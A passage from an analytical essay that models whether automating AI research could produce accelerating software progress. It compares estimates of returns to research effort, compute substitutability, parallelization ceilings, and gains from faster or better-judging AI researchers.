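The evidence for λ is weaker. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who made a similar calculation, took λ = 0.7 from an earlier model by Davidson. Davidson preferred 0.4 but conceded that there was very little evidence to determine the value. Greenblatt found it hard to believe that, as λ = 0.4 implies, a thousand average researchers would achieve only as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast. But the same exponent implies that a thousand researchers match a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, which Greenblatt found reasonable. Greenblatt ended up near 0.55 for the range that matters. The exchange suggests that λ is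 higher in small groups than in large ones. If so, any single value will overstate the benefit of going from thousands of researchers to millions.

### Estimates that put r below 1

Greenblatt assumed that each year algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient, hardware grows fourfold, and labour grows 1.6-fold after the penalty for working in parallel. With a weight of 0.6 on labour, these numbers give an r of 0.9 once a mistake that Greenblatt acknowledged is corrected. Davidson argued that each doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of AI labour, because it makes the AIs more capable as well as more numerous. Greenblatt came to agree with this adjustment, which raises r to about 1.8.

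Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reached a much lower figure from data on OpenAI since late 2022. They assumed that software became about 3 times as efficient each year, while OpenAI's spending on computing power grew 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. They inferred from how AI companies divide their research budgets that chips have a weight of about two thirds and labour one third. These numbers give an r of 0.96 if researchers and chips grow together, and 0.32 if only researchers do.

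| Estimate | λ | Weight on labour, α | r with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Greenblatt, counting efficiency only | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Greenblatt, counting ability too | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Ho and Whitfill | not estimated separately | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Two assumptions explain most of the gap between 0.32 and 1.8. Raising the weight on labour to Greenblatt's 0.6 doubles Ho and Whitfill's estimate to 0.64. Counting each doubling of efficiency as two doublings of labour doubles it again, to 1.28. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much experiments matter and how much a smarter model adds to labour, and much less about how fast AI software has improved.

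The weight on chips is particularly uncertain. AI researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would progress 40 per cent more slowly, which implies a weight of 0.22. Greenblatt's guess that they would be 2.5 times slower implies 0.4. Ho and Whitfill use two thirds, a figure based on spending. Such a figure equals the true weight only if markets are competitive and companies buy no more chips than their current research needs. A company that expects AI to do its research soon has good reason to buy chips early, so its spending could exaggerate how much it depends on them today. But researchers who imagine losing nine tenths of their chips may overestimate how well they would cope.

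Ho and Whitfill also warn that their measures of effort leave out research done elsewhere. OpenAI's staff use ideas from universities and rival companies. If effort outside OpenAI grew more slowly than effort inside it, research effort as a whole grew more slowly than they assumed, and r is higher than they estimated.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

When R is a product of labour and chips, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. A more general model lets the ease of replacement vary. Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the wage of a researcher rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company will use σ per cent more computing power per researcher. With equal weights on the two inputs, research effort is:

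R = (½L^s + ½C^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The product formula, with α = 0.5, is the special case σ = 1. The table shows what happens when the two inputs start out equal and the number of researchers then rises a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays the same.

| σ | Research effort multiplied by | Rate of progress multiplied by, at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 29 |
| 1 | 32 | 7.9 |
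| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

At σ = 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could at most double research effort. Better software keeps adding researchers, but the extra researchers contribute almost nothing, so the feedback loop breaks down and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. This would happen even if r had been 3 or 4 in the past, when companies were adding chips as well as people.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of about 2.6, which would mean that researchers and chips can easily replace each other. But the companies' best models also grew enormously, so experiments on models close to the best became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted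 these experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin of error includes zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version, though they say it changed their minds only moderately. The data are poor. For example, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used the same ratio of research computing to training computing in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The size of the gap between the two results also suggests that the answer depends mainly on which experiments researchers need, and company accounts do not contain that information.

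Davidson replied to this work that better software reduces the compute needed to run both AI researchers and experiments. If an improvement halves the compute needed for each, the same chips can support twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration returns to λ/β > 1. Whitfill accepted the point, but it holds only while researchers can learn what they need from experiments on models of a fixed level of ability. If useful experiments require models close to the best current one, and the company uses the compute it saves to train larger models, each experiment needs as much compute as before.

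Eth and Davidson think researchers could often avoid large experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Work on prompting and on tools for agents needs little training. A large AI workforce could also check its experiments for bugs before running them and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. These are good reasons to expect that research effort can replace some computing power, but weaker evidence that it could keep doing so through a thousandfold increase in researchers, because a company can eliminate bugs and wasted runs only once.

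The supply of chips is also unlikely to stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so software research might cross the threshold with outside help even if it could not do so alone. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produced infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation spread fast enough. But factories and power stations take years to build, so this feedback probably matters more over the decade after automation than in the first months.

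*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* states the condition in a form that companies could check as they go. It multiplies the strengths of the links along each route by which better algorithms lead to further improvements, then adds up the results for all the routes. Progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, this requires each extra point to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and coauthors calculate from companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, ten points of progress would make research 2.4 times as productive, whereas acceleration requires 4 times. They also find that the figure has been rising, so the current shortfall is only weak evidence that it will still be below the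 threshold next year.

### A ceiling on useful effort

Even a workforce with enough chips may run into Trammell's parallelization ceiling, here called P. In Trammell's model, usable effort is the smaller of P and the raw effort R:

growth rate of A = c × min(R, P)^λ × A^(−β)

P rises with anything that helps a project divide up its work and recombine the results. Trammell's examples are a simulator good enough to test many changes to a production line at once, and the tools Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of agents. Some research also consists of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more such sequences to run side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. A company also couldn't avoid the sequence by trying every setting of a model's parameters at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters has so many possible settings that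 storing them all would take a structure far larger than light could cross in the age of the universe.

Suppose that the ceiling is already binding when AI takes over research, and that it rises as A^θ while the number of researchers rises in proportion to A. Putting the ceiling into the formula in place of R gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(θλ−β)

Progress now accelerates only if θ × r is above 1. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers (θ of 1 or more), the condition for acceleration is still the usual r > 1. If it rises more slowly but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research (θ between 1/r and 1), progress accelerates more gradually. If it rises just fast enough to offset that difficulty (θ = 1/r), automation makes growth faster without making it accelerate. With a still lower θ, growth would slow down.

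Past values of r are therefore no longer enough to determine whether software alone could drive an explosion. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. If so, R was below P in the past, and past data show how progress responded to R but not how fast P can rise. A historical r below 1 would still rule out an explosion driven by software alone, since a ceiling can only reduce useful effort. An r above 1 would not be enough to establish that one would occur, because the ceiling would also have to rise fast enough. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of A would have to raise the ceiling by at least 78 per cent at r = 1.2, but only 26 per cent at r = 3.

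For example, if a company goes from 1,000 researchers to 1,000,000 but can use only 10,000 of them at once, its rate of progress at λ = 0.7 rises 5-fold instead of 126-fold, and the other 990,000 add nothing at first. The table extends this comparison, assuming that r is 1.4, that chips grow with the workforce as needed, and that software efficiency doubled every six months before automation, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate for recent AI. The last column gives the time at which the formula reaches infinity. No real software will do that, but the time is a convenient measure of how quickly progress accelerates.

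| Assumption | First jump | Time to infinity in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7, no ceiling | 126 times | 10 days |
| λ = 0.4, no ceiling | 16 times | 4.8 months |
| λ = 0.7, ceiling of 10,000 that rises in proportion to A | 5 times | 8.6 months |
| λ = 0.7, ceiling of 10,000 that rises as A^0.8 | 5 times | 2.4 years |
| λ = 0.7, ceiling of 10,000 that rises as A^0.71 | 5 times | never |

All five rows have the same r, so no one could distinguish them using the historical record. In the third row, the ceiling rises as fast as the workforce, which is the case where Trammell says the usual result still holds. Progress accelerates there, but it takes 25 times as long as in the first row because the ceiling starts a hundred times too low. The timing therefore depends on both the ceiling's level when AI takes over and how fast it rises afterwards.

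The ten days in the first row also show why some limit of this kind is needed, since training a leading model takes months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a different model, in which the length of the development cycle limits how fast improvements can build on one another once research itself is very quick. Companies could shorten the cycle. Eth and Davidson point out that if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulations, the results hardly changed. But their first jump was 8-fold, and a 126-fold jump would put much more strain on the schedule.

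Tom Davidson has criticised Trammell's model, including its use for predicting when AI will reach a given level of ability. It is fair to separate that question from what happens afterwards, because until AI can do all the research, the workforce will probably grow gradually, and coordination tools may keep up with it as they have in the past. Keeping up with a sudden thousandfold increase would be harder. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion of technology, but treats the ceiling as one more unknown that affects whether and when it happens. Nobody has estimated P or θ for AI research, so the model can show that existing forecasts are incomplete but cannot yet produce better ones.

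A ceiling inside one company need not limit the whole industry. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sharing improvements between organisations can make progress accelerate across the industry even if no single organisation could achieve that acceleration alone. Ten companies that each reach their ceiling might together use ten times as many researchers as one, but if they keep their results secret, they will duplicate much of the work.

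### Faster, better and cheaper researchers

The penalties apply to the number of researchers, but software progress does more than increase that number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two of its effects. Efficiency is the research output that AI gets from each unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and a gain in efficiency works like population growth. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. A company that still needs people for a tenth of its research could double its AI workforce many times and still have to wait for the same few people, whereas a more capable model might remove the delay.

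Making copies cheaper to run only adds researchers, so duplicated work and the shortage of chips still reduce the gain, and any ceiling still limits it. A company can gain more by using some of the savings to run the copies faster. Greenblatt estimates that shrinking a model enough to make it eight times cheaper to run also makes it about twice as fast. At λ = 0.7 and with enough chips, eight times as many researchers at the old speed would raise the rate of progress 4.3-fold. Four times as many, each twice as fast, would raise it 5.3-fold for the same running cost.

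Faster thinking avoids the penalty for duplicated work. It also helps when the number of researchers is limited, because 10,000 researchers can do more in a day if each thinks faster. But it does not make an experiment finish sooner.

Better judgement is the only one of the three that can ease every constraint. A researcher who chooses experiments well learns more from each one, and so needs fewer chips, colleagues and rounds of testing. In the formula, better judgement raises c, which directly multiplies the rate of progress. Trammell lists it among the ways automation could speed up research without more researchers, and notes that the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, represents it as "research taste". It can make a large difference to a forecast. Davidson and Houlden report estimates for *AI 2027* in which an AI that matches the best human programmers would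 make software progress 5 times as fast, and one that also surpasses the best human researchers would make it 417 times as fast.

Some forecasters argue that judgement could improve a great deal. The best human researchers seem to learn perhaps ten times as much per experiment as merely very good ones, despite having brains of nearly the same size and similar training. If such small differences matter so much, AI developers might be able to build models with much better judgement than the best people, because they can change far more than evolution did. They could also train a model to predict the results of tens of thousands of past experiments, which is more practice than any human gets. The argument is plausible, but it relies on an informal impression of how much researchers differ, and a famous researcher's record also reflects luck, good colleagues and a large budget. Today's models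 also start from a low level, since the best of them agreed with experts about safety proposals only 60 per cent of the time.
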